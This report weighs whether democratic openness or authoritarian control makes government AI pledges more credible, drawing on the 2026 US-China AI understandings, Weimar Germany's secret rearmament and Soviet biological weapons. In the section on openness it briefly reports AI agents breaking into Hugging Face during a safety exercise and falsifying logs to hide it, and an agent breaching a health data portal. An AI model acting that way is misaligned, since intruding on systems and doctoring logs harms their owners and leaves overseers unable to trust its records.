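# Democratic Transparency and Authoritarian Control as Grounds for Trusting AI Pledges

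## The two arguments and the AI pledges they are applied to

Governments have begun to make promises to one another about artificial intelligence, such as to keep people in charge of weapons or to warn each other when a system goes wrong. A government that receives such a promise has to decide how far to believe it, usually without being able to inspect the other side's laboratories. There are two opposing arguments about whose promises deserve more trust. One is that a democracy's promise does, because journalists, courts and insiders would expose a breach. The other is that an authoritarian state is more trustworthy because it can make its companies do what it has promised.

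A rival may have little information with which to judge an AI pledge, as a promise from November 2026 shows. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives the full remark. (Bessent said "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) But neither side put the agreement into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

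The official Chinese account is similar to Bessent's but not identical. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. The report does not mention military decisions. The remark is Xi's own, and the reporters' list of what the two sides jointly agreed mentions a plan of action for stable relations but not AI. 张 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reported for the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions.

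Washington has Xi's sentence, whatever Trump and Bessent heard in the room, and outside analysts' reading of the Chinese army. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do, which is a motive for taking humans out of those decisions. Beijing has a television interview and a good deal of public American material. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, an article for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to Beijing, mentions two items that any Chinese analyst could read: Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Congress has not passed two bills from June that aim to preserve human judgment in the US military. Neither item is evidence of a breach, but they may still make Beijing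 more suspicious, although people who praise openness tend to assume that it can only reassure.

### Pledges, breaches and ways of finding out

In this report, a *pledge* is a government's promise to other governments that it and the companies under its law will keep to a stated limit or practice. The White House accord with AI companies is not a pledge, because those companies made their promises to their own government. A rival's *discount* is the probability it assigns, given everything it can see, that the other side is not keeping the pledge.

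A pledge can fail in two ways. In *state cheating*, the government orders the breach or knowingly allows it. For example, an army might let software launch strikes on its own while the country's diplomats deny it. In *company evasion*, a company breaks the limit against its own government's wishes. For example, a laboratory might train a larger model than the rules permit and hide this from its regulator. If the regulator finds out and allows it, the case becomes state cheating.

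Rivals learn of breaches by two routes. One is *domestic exposure*, in which a country's own press, whistleblowers, courts or legislature discover the breach. The other is *external monitoring*, which includes satellites, air sampling, inspection, espionage and any other method that does not depend on the suspected country's society. *Societal verification*, a long-standing term in arms control, is a more deliberate version of domestic exposure in which citizens and professionals monitor a treaty and report breaches in their own country. The *miss rate* is the chance that a breach stays hidden from rivals over a stated period. The period matters because a newspaper that uncovers a weapons programme after fifteen years is too late for a rival that needed to know in the first two or three.

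### The argument from exposure

1. A breach that is worth committing needs many people: engineers, officers, managers, suppliers, accountants.
2. Among many people, some will object, and some of those will talk.
3. In a democracy the press can print what they say, courts can compel documents and legislators can summon officials.
4. So a breach is likely to surface.
5. A government that expects a breach to surface, and to cost it something, is less likely to commit one.
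6. So rivals should discount a democracy's pledge less.

The first two premises rest on simple arithmetic. If *n* people know of a breach, and each independently has a chance *p* of disclosing it within the period, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 0.5%, a figure invented for illustration, the breach would stay secret about 90% of the time with 20 people who know, about 37% with 200, and less than 1% with 1,000.

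The formula's assumption that people act "independently" is weak. A security service screens everyone on a secret project for loyalty, and they all face the same prison sentence if they talk. What keeps one person silent tends to keep the others silent, so the true miss rate is higher than the formula gives, perhaps far higher. Someone also has to believe the person who talks. The first premise fits some AI limits better than others. A very large training run takes chips, electricity and a sizeable staff, while removing a human approval step from targeting software might take a small team with security clearances.

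The fifth premise requires both that a breach be discovered and that the government lose something as a result. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a breach and lose *L* if it were discovered, and the miss rate is *m*. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever *G* is greater than (1 − *m*)*L*. Even near-certain discovery will not deter a leader who expects to lose little from it. The loss may come from a rival that retaliates or from voters who punish a leader for publicly breaking his word, which political scientists call an *audience cost*. How large either loss would be is an open question.

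Even if the risk of exposure fails to deter breaches, it can still help a rival judge whether a pledge has been kept. A long period without a reported breach is some evidence that nobody has committed one if breaches usually become public, but almost no evidence if they hardly ever do.

### The argument from command

1. Companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time.
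2. So a government that makes a promise about frontier AI is mostly promising what its companies will do.
3. Those companies have their own reasons to break a limit, chiefly money and the wish to stay ahead of competitors.
4. A promise about other people's conduct is worth no more than the promiser's power to secure that conduct.
5. An authoritarian state has more of that power over its companies than a democracy has.
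6. So rivals should discount an authoritarian state's pledge less.

The power in the fourth premise is *state command*, a government's practical ability to make its companies do what the government has promised. Because the ability is practical, an informal telephone call to a chief executive may give a government much more command than a statute that no official enforces.

The fourth premise seems right, since it is hard to promise what someone else will do. But the argument doesn't show that the government wants to keep its word, only that it can make companies do what it wants. The conclusion follows only if the rival already believes the government is sincere, and a rival who believed that would have much less to worry about.

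### Where the arguments meet

The exposure argument applies to both state cheating and company evasion, since an engineer can tell a reporter about a secret programme run by a ministry or by her employer, and a court can demand papers from either. The command argument applies only to company evasion, because even firm government control over companies does nothing to prevent a breach that the government itself has ordered.

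Authoritarian control may even help a state cheat. A government that can order a company to stop a training run can also order it to start one in secret, forbid the staff to speak of it and silence an editor who asks. This control therefore gives a rival reason to discount the government's pledge less, because companies are less likely to evade it, but also reason to discount it more, because cheating by the state is more likely to go undetected.

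Openness can also work against a country, because a rival that simply counts scandals will penalise the country where they become public. VOA's examples of accidents that the two governments might need to discuss were American in origin. Nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Perhaps American companies have more accidents of this sort, or perhaps Chinese companies have them as well and nobody abroad hears of it.

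"Democracy" and "authoritarian state" are shorthand for the traits the two arguments depend on. The exposure argument depends on reporters who can publish without permission, judges who can order a ministry to hand over its files, and laws that protect people who speak up. The command argument depends on traits such as legal powers over companies and officials able to use them. These traits vary among democracies and among authoritarian states. One democracy may jail a leaker whom another would protect, and one dictatorship may direct its companies closely while another cannot get an order carried out far from the capital. The traits also vary by subject, so reporters who follow a commercial laboratory week by week may know nothing about a secret military programme in the same city.

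### The US-China understandings of late 2026

The understanding with the clearest text dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry described both in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the shared terms are vague. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

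In a speech on November 10, a little over a week before Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also recalls that when Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

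The pledge to hold a dialogue contains very little that anyone could break. A government can fail to turn up, but the other side will notice. The pledge to exchange testing practices is similar, except that a delegation could hold back its most worrying results.

The incident channel is a vague but real pledge, because each side undertakes to report its own AI incidents. It can fail through company evasion, when a company hides an accident from its own government, or through state cheating, when the government knows and keeps quiet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The command argument has real force for company evasion, since Washington cannot pass on a warning it never received, but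 it doesn't help with state cheating. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, raises the case of AI agents that accidentally get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A company's accident and a state's operation can look the same from outside, and LaRoche finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

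Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, argued before the November round that the channel could not rest on a verbal promise. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss") lists the matters to settle: which incidents a side must report, how fast, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not. These terms would not amount to external monitoring, but they would at least give both sides a shared idea of what a breach is.

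The human-control understanding from Shenzhen lacks even this much. Bessent's wording shifts between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could satisfy the understanding by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, and notes that nobody has published rules or a way of checking them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, likewise found on November 28 that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

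This pledge also has almost nothing to do with the command argument. Armies belong to governments, so a deliberate breach would nearly always be cheating by the state, and Washington can learn nothing about the Chinese army's intentions from Xi's hold over Chinese AI companies. The exposure argument is more relevant, but it also has a gap. Liao told VOA he worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would still press the button, no one would have given an illegal order, and there might be no secret for a whistleblower to reveal.

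The closest precedent is a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, trace the official talks back to a first round in Geneva earlier that year. They judge the results modest, and the nuclear agreement was the main one. Bessent's version would apply the same idea to a much wider range of military action.

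The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the next exchange and described the September round, under Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first. On November 24, a caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month, which suggests that the Shenzhen summit had not counted as the dialogue. As of November 28, it is unclear whether the two teams met on the 27th. Farm trade talks ended that same week, and China's Commerce Ministry announced them the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But AI is a more delicate subject, and one day without news is weak evidence that the teams did not meet.

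## Germany's secret rearmament and its press in the 1920s

The US-China understandings on AI are only weeks old, and nobody has yet caught either government breaking one, so older promises offer a longer record to examine. Germany's army broke the country's promises about arms for most of the 1920s, even though Germany had most of the conditions that the exposure argument relies on: competing newspapers, foreign correspondents in the capital, and an elected parliament, the Reichstag, whose opposition was willing to embarrass ministers.

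### What Germany promised and what its army did

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, limited its army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men. Other restrictions appear in the annotated text from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Article 198 banned military and naval air forces (*Air clauses*). Articles 170 and 171 banned Germany from importing arms and from making or importing poison gas and tanks (*Armament, munitions and material*). Germany also agreed not to send military missions abroad (*Recruiting and military training*).

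The victors had inspectors to check all this. Under the terms in the Office of the Historian's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, the inspectors could go anywhere in German territory as often as they liked. That is far more external monitoring than anyone has proposed for the AI understandings.

The Reichswehr evaded inspectors by working in the Soviet Union. It trained fighter pilots at Lipetsk from 1926 to 1933, under the cover name "Scientific Experimental and Personnel Training Station", and tank commanders at Kama, near Kazan, from 1929 to 1933. German and Soviet chemists tested poison gas at Tomka, near Volsk, from 1926 to 1933 by some accounts and from 1928 to 1931 by others. A lawyer might have defended Kama and Tomka by arguing that Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles banned tanks and gas only in Germany. Lipetsk was harder to defend because the ban on an air force was not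 limited to German territory.

Versailles differs from an AI pledge because the victors imposed it. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner 1992), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes such postwar controls as coercive and often punitive, and argues that the coercion keeps them from becoming lasting agreements. Breaking an imposed promise may even be popular at home, so a government that does so may face no audience cost. But in May 1926, as relations improved after the Locarno treaties on its western borders, Germany negotiated a new aviation agreement with the Allies. Germany confirmed that it would have no military air force and accepted a limit of 36 licensed pilots in the army and navy, while the Allies withdrew their air inspectors. This agreement was much closer to a freely given pledge, yet Germany was training fighter pilots at Lipetsk that same year.

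### The exposures of December 1926

On December 3, 1926, Frederick Voigt, Berlin correspondent of the Manchester Guardian, published the first of two reports on secret military cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union. The historian Frank McDonough recounts the affair in a book excerpt in Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024). Voigt had learned that the aircraft maker Junkers had agreed with the Soviet government to build military aircraft factories, that there were plans for Soviet plants to make poison gas for both countries, and that a ship carrying Soviet munitions to Germany had sunk in the Baltic. His second report, on December 6, described a Junkers plant in Moscow that was to build 100 aircraft for German use. German officers had travelled to Russia on false passports.

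On December 9 the Social Democrats' newspaper, Vorwärts, printed the revelations in Germany. The party also heard from dockers in Stettin, who had seen freighters bring in Russian artillery shells for the Reichswehr and admitted taking extra pay to keep quiet. The exposure argument predicts this kind of leak, because smuggling shells by sea requires dockers, and some may talk even when paid not to.

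Others who knew about illegal military activity had kept quiet for political reasons. A cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, reports that the Socialist Party had long held information about illegal units in Silesia before publishing any, and was still withholding some. The cable also mentions a reluctance to supply French nationalists with material. An army's critics, like its officers, can evidently keep quiet out of patriotism, which is another reason to doubt that people who share a secret decide independently whether to reveal it.

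Philipp Scheidemann, a prominent Social Democratic deputy, raised the matter in the Reichstag on December 16. Parliamentary immunity protected him from prosecution as he described the cooperation in detail and called for the defence minister, Otto Gessler, to resign. Nationalist deputies called him a traitor and walked out. Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926) reported that the chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to answer the speech because, he said, it concerned past events that his government had not had time to investigate. The next day the Reichstag voted no confidence in his cabinet by 249 to 171, and the cabinet resigned.

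The Nationalists helped bring down Marx's government two weeks after the newspaper report because they wanted to join the next one, and they blamed the man who had revealed the breach. The government's fall is therefore weaker evidence of a heavy audience cost than its timing suggests. A later chancellor could learn from it that a scandal might topple a weak coalition, but had little reason to conclude that German politics would punish secret rearmament as such.

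### The Weltbühne article and the trial

On March 12, 1929, Die Weltbühne, a small Berlin weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published another disclosure. The aircraft designer Walter Kreiser wrote the article under a pseudonym and spent most of its five and a half pages on the general state of German aviation. In the last page and a half, he indicated that the Reichswehr was secretly building an air force inside Germany. The Reichswehr had help from Lufthansa's coastal flight centre and kept a secret department at Johannisthal-Adlershof airfield.

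The government risked more leaks if it ignored the article, but if it prosecuted, it would in effect admit the breach. The foreign ministry resisted a trial because it worried about Germany's position at the coming disarmament conference in Geneva. Three ministries reached a compromise in the spring of 1931, and prosecutors charged both men more than two years after the article appeared.

The court heard the case in November 1931 and excluded the press and the public. Witnesses from the defence and transport ministries testified that the article was true and that its contents should have stayed secret. The judges rejected all 19 defence witnesses and refused to hear evidence that foreign countries already knew of the activities. On November 23 they convicted Ossietzky and Kreiser under the law against betraying military secrets and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. People often mistakenly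 call this a treason conviction, though the judges did say that the facts would have supported treason too.

The judges' reasoning was worse for journalists than the sentence. They held that a citizen owed loyalty to his own country and could not denounce its violations of international treaties on his own initiative. A reporter who uncovered a treaty breach could therefore no longer argue in his defence that the secret was illegal. Present-day whistleblower laws try to provide that defence in some cases. The judges also treated the defendants' pacifism as evidence of criminal intent.

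Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky entered prison in May 1932 and came out under a Christmas amnesty after 227 days. It is hard to know how much reporting the verdict prevented, because nobody can count the articles that editors decided not to print. There was also little time to see an effect, because the Nazis arrested Ossietzky again in February 1933, some fifteen months after the verdict, and destroyed the free press. Exposing secret rearmament was already dangerous before 1931. Courts had sent pacifists to prison for 10 to 15 years for revealing illegal arms caches, and members of secret paramilitary units had murdered people they took for traitors. Ossietzky himself called a treason trial a natural occupational risk for journalists who criticised the Reichswehr.

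The prosecution helped Germany's rivals in one way, by confirming the magazine's claim, since a conviction for betraying a military secret implies that the secret is real. The day after the verdict, the New York Evening Post predicted that critics of Germany would cite the court more than the article.

### How long the secret lasted, and how long the breach did

The start of the cooperation is harder to date than its exposure. In October 1928 a Socialist deputy named Künstler gave Vorwärts further documents, according to a cable in Papers Past's *Germany and Soviet*. They covered arrangements the two sides negotiated in 1922 and 1923, and included letters from a "mixed commission" to Professor Junkers and others that show contacts as early as December 1921. The documents came with a key to the code names, in which "the firm N.N." meant the Junkers works and "cases" meant aeroplanes.

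The secret lasted five years before Voigt's first report if counted from December 1921, and just under three if counted from the end of 1923. Rumours reached London much sooner. In June 1922, according to Hansard (1922), the record of Britain's Parliament, a British minister said that the government had received many reports of German arms going to Russia but no definite proof. A rival that needed good evidence within two years would therefore have had only rumours, though it would have had the evidence within five. The flying school came up in public a little later than the factories, when a member of Parliament asked Arthur Henderson, foreign secretary between 1929 and 1931, about press reports that Germans were training in Russia as military airmen.

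The cooperation continued for more than six years after Scheidemann's speech in December 1926. A cable of December 20, in Papers Past's *German Political Crisis*, reported a general view that attempts at secret arming "must in future fail", which the exposure argument would also imply. But the Kama school opened in 1929. The schools closed in 1933 because the Nazis had come to power and moved the training to Germany, where they announced an air force in March 1935.

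One comparison within the case does favour the exposure argument. Germany and the Soviet Union shared the secret, but all of these disclosures came from the German side, through dockers, deputies, a German magazine and a British reporter in Berlin. When Scheidemann spoke, a Communist deputy denied any dealings between the Reichswehr and Russia. The Soviet Union had its own reasons for secrecy and was much better at it, as it later was with biological weapons.

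### Why the Allies did so little

The Allies agreed to withdraw their main inspectors on December 12, 1926, nine days after Voigt's first report and four days before Scheidemann's speech. The inspectors left on January 31, 1927.

The Allies made the decision knowing that Germany had not fully disarmed. In July 1926 Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that he was sorry to say German disarmament was not entirely satisfactory (Hansard, 1926). A cable in Papers Past's *Disarming Germany* reported that the Allies' military experts unanimously agreed in December that it was incomplete. When Marshal Ferdinand Foch of France then announced that Germany had fully complied, TIME's *Momentous Transition* said this was untrue and that Foch knew it better than anyone. Its explanation was that the Allies thought that Germany had disarmed enough to keep France safe and that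 they could not hold "a great republic" to the letter of the treaty forever.

Émile Vandervelde, Belgium's foreign minister, gave a fuller version of this reasoning in Papers Past's *Germany Broken*. He admitted that a few more months of inspection might do some good. But he argued that Locarno had given the Allies a guarantee they had sought since 1919, that Germany could not launch a decisive attack in the west for some years, and that nobody could permanently stop millions of people from rearming. This was a reasonable judgment about the near future, but it also meant that evidence of a breach was unwelcome, because acting on it would have endangered an agreement the Allies valued more than full compliance. Washington or Beijing might be in a similar position if a breach of an AI pledge came to light during trade negotiations.

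British ministers found a new reason for inaction each time the subject came up:

- In April 1927 Chamberlain ruled out an appeal to the League of Nations unless someone reported a "clear infraction", according to Hansard (1927).
- Asked about gas bombs from Russia, the junior minister Godfrey Locker-Lampson acknowledged that arms imports had contravened Article 170. But in the exchange in Hansard's *Russian Arms and Ammunition Imports*, he blamed "subordinate departments", said that Berlin had stopped the traffic, and would not commit himself to asking for an assurance.
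- In December 1928 he set aside an allegation that a German works was making gas bombs as "only the question of a Press report", as Hansard (1928) records.
- Henderson, asked about the airmen in Russia, replied in Hansard's *Germany Air Force* that it would be "most improper" to put such a question to the German government, though he promised to find out whether the reports were accurate.

The British government found press reports too weak to act on but was unwilling to ask Germany for stronger evidence. Official inspectors' findings had no more effect. The Allies sent their commission's final report to the League in July 1927, and it was still in the League's archives in 1933, according to Hansard (1933). A Belgian senator eventually got parts of it published, and these described hidden arms and illegal fortifications, as Papers Past's *Germany’s Obligations* reported. Better detection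 would not have helped much, because the Allies had already decided to do little.

The German press lowered *m*, the miss rate in the earlier inequality, over several years. But *L*, the loss on discovery, was too small to outweigh the gain from cheating, even if discovery had been certain. At most, exposure changed how Germany cheated. If Berlin told London the truth, the arms shipments that dockers could see ended, while the schools deep inside Russia continued.

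### Who was cheating

A defender of the exposure argument can reply that Weimar Germany was only partly a democracy, because its elected ministers did not fully control the army or the courts. There is much truth in this. Papers Past's *Crisis in Reichstag* reports Scheidemann as saying that the Reichswehr had become a state within a state. Walter Lohmann, a naval captain, ran a secret rearmament programme for the defence ministry until 1927 and far exceeded his authority in doing so. The court that jailed Ossietzky for revealing a treaty breach had earlier sided with the paramilitary murderers, reasoning that citizens may defend the state's vital interests. If officers were deceiving their own ministers, the early breach was evasion by the army rather than cheating by the state or evasion by companies.

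That defence is much weaker for the years after 1926. Once Scheidemann had spoken, ministers had good reason to ask what else the army was doing in Russia, and any breach they let continue was cheating by the state. In the same debate Joseph Wirth, a former chancellor, defended without embarrassment the policy of securing the Polish frontier, which had led to most of the irregularities. Civilian ministries also agreed to the trial of Ossietzky and Kreiser, so the judges did not act alone.

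Accepting the reply also limits the exposure argument to democracies whose ministers actually command their armed forces and whose judges will not jail people for revealing an illegal secret. A rival would have to check both conditions before discounting a democracy's pledges less, and they are hardest to check for secret military work, the subject of the Shenzhen understanding on human control.

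## Secret biological weapons research in the Soviet Union and the United States

Weimar Germany's press exposed a breach that the government then let continue, but that case offers no comparison with another country under the same treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it, neither had to admit inspectors, and both later ran secret projects in the field it covers. The Soviet programme was an enormous breach, and the country's rivals waited about seventeen years for decisive evidence of it. The American projects were tiny and perhaps legal, and a newspaper described them within about four years.

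### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and entered into force on March 26, 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office, its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes.

*The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the treaty's ban on germs covers only types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a laboratory may grow some anthrax to test a vaccine. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The treaty doesn't define defensive research or set a permitted quantity. The same experiment could be lawful in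 one laboratory and a breach in another, and an outsider would have to work out each government's purpose to tell the difference.

Britain's draft of the treaty included verification and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to CISSM (2013), a presentation on the Soviet programme from the University of Maryland's security studies centre. Arkady Shevchenko, an adviser to the Soviet foreign minister who later defected, recalled that Soviet officers refused to give up their stocks but told the diplomats to sign anyway, since without international controls "who would know anyway?" The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) quotes the passage as a first clue to why Moscow cheated. In terms of the earlier inequality, the officers thought the miss rate was close to 1, so the loss on discovery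 was almost irrelevant.

### Biopreparat's civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces a new and much larger effort, built on genetic engineering, to a top-secret 1971 edict ordering the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg dates its founding to a Communist Party directive of 1973. The state was cheating from the beginning. If Zilinskas is right, Soviet leaders ordered the breach before they signed the treaty, and even Leitenberg's date falls two years before they ratified it.

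Biopreparat's customer was a directorate of the Defence Ministry, and its 150 managers were officers on loan from the military. Officially it belonged to the civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industry, and its plants did make ordinary products. According to Leitenberg, it had 25,000 employees in the 1980s, about 1,000 of them scientists, with 18 institutes, five plants, a large store in Siberia and a budget of 100 million roubles a year. Some of the plants kept idle equipment ready to start production at short notice.

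Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who defected in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek, gave higher figures. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, Alibek (1999) told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that over 60,000 people took some part in the whole programme. Nobody outside knows how many did forbidden work. In late 1994 the US Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated the number at anywhere from 6,500 to 25,000. Leitenberg nonetheless judged the Soviet research effort at least ten times as large as the American one at its peak in the late 1960s.

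According to the exposure argument's first premise, a secret programme with that many employees should leak. Biopreparat reduced the risk by telling its employees different stories. According to CISSM, an institute presented itself to the neighbourhood as a civilian laboratory, although only about 15% of its work was civilian. Staff with more access were told that it was developing defences against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the work was offensive, and at Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 out of 4,200 people had that clearance.

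Many others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, remarked that only an infant could have failed to see it. But the KGB had two departments in every institute, which controlled documents and communications. It also gave the scientists occasional briefings in which it claimed, without evidence, that the Americans were doing the same work. *Pravda* reported the treaty's entry into force without printing its first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Biopreparat's scientists have since claimed that nobody told them about the treaty. That claim may be self-serving, but societal verification is hard to imagine among people who have not seen the treaty's terms and think the other side has already broken it.

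### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology site called Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what had happened. News of the accident leaked abroad that autumn despite the KGB.

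American intelligence looked harder at its own material only after British and West German newspapers picked up the story. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. Nobody had had a reason to examine the satellite evidence when it was collected months earlier. Leaked reports and external monitoring were much more useful together than either was alone.

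The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret paper from a White House file of March 1980, records that an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented: it accepted that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks but found too little evidence that the site was currently producing any.

Washington protested six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan. CISSM paraphrases two of the Soviet replies, which accused the Americans of harming the convention and destroying détente. From 1984, the annual American arms control reports also listed the Soviet Union as in breach. But the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak persisted. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum to the deputy director of central intelligence, Einsel (1988)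 noted a public meeting on the outbreak at the National Academy of Sciences and others planned at Johns Hopkins and Harvard.

The best evidence against the meat story came in November 1994, when the journal Science published *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). The study found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther out along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The study concluded that anthrax had escaped from the site into the air. The Russian and American researchers had spent two years interviewing survivors and had used Russian public health records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994). The study appeared fifteen and a half years after the accident, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

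### The defectors and the visits

The decisive evidence about the whole programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials learned from him that a system of nominally civilian laboratories was working on weapons. The British were careful with him at first because the West knew so little about him, according to The Guardian (2001). Alibek later confirmed his account.

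CISSM dates the defection to October 1989, seventeen and a half years after the treaty opened for signature and a little over fourteen and a half after it entered into force. Zilinskas dates it to March of that year, which would shorten both intervals by seven months. Even measured from the founding of Biopreparat in 1973, the secret lasted about sixteen years. A rival relying on Sverdlovsk alone would have had strong grounds for suspicion after seven years of the treaty, but no evidence accepted by every agency in its own government.

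Pasechnik spoke up, as the exposure argument predicts insiders will. But he had to leave the country to do it, and he told foreign intelligence officers instead of a newspaper or a parliament. A defector therefore substitutes for domestic exposure in a country that prevents it, but a rival can't count on one turning up.

The British and American governments kept the matter quiet too. When they protested to Moscow in May 1990, they said they wanted no public discussion. Alibek brought the written Soviet reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied to his Western counterparts that there was a programme. According to CISSM, the two governments were patient because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further while hardliners threatened him. The Allies had a similar reason for going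 easy on Germany after Locarno.

Western teams first visited Soviet laboratories in 1991. The programme was still running, and Alibek testified that the Soviet side hid the evidence as best it could. In January 1992, nearly twenty years after the convention was signed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted to "a lag in implementing" it. He banned all biological weapons work in April, and in September the three governments agreed on visits to non-military sites with unlimited access, sampling and interviews, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

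On those visits, in 1993 and 1994, American and British inspectors saw a large infrastructure that had no commercial purpose and still had links to the military. But the Russian army never opened its own laboratories. Its negotiators first demanded agreed definitions and rules of procedure, and then access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Russian officials also accused the American drug company Pfizer, which Russian inspectors had visited, of making biological weapons. Zilinskas found that the military institutes were still closed in 2016 and that senior officials were again claiming the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

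Much of the record comes from defectors, so its details deserve some caution. Alibek told Congress that a tularemia outbreak among German troops in 1942 was very likely a Soviet attack, but CISSM calls that allegation spurious. It also rejects his claims about germ warheads for the SS-18, an intercontinental missile. Even without Alibek's testimony, Pasechnik's account, the visits and Yeltsin's admission all support the existence and rough scale of the programme.

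### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed that the United States had been doing secret research of its own. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described three projects, each of which copied a step that an enemy would have to take to build a germ arsenal.

In Clear Vision, a project that began in 1997, the CIA studied a small Soviet bomb designed to release germs as a fine mist. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs. Its spies failed to obtain one, so it had a model built without a fuse and some other parts. A contractor, Battelle, tested how well the model spread a harmless substitute for germs. The agency ended the project in 2000.

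In 1999, Pentagon experts began assembling a small germ factory in the Nevada desert to see whether a terrorist could build one with equipment anyone can buy. The project, Bacchus, also used harmless substitutes. *Project Jefferson*, an online summary, lists it as a sister project of the other two.

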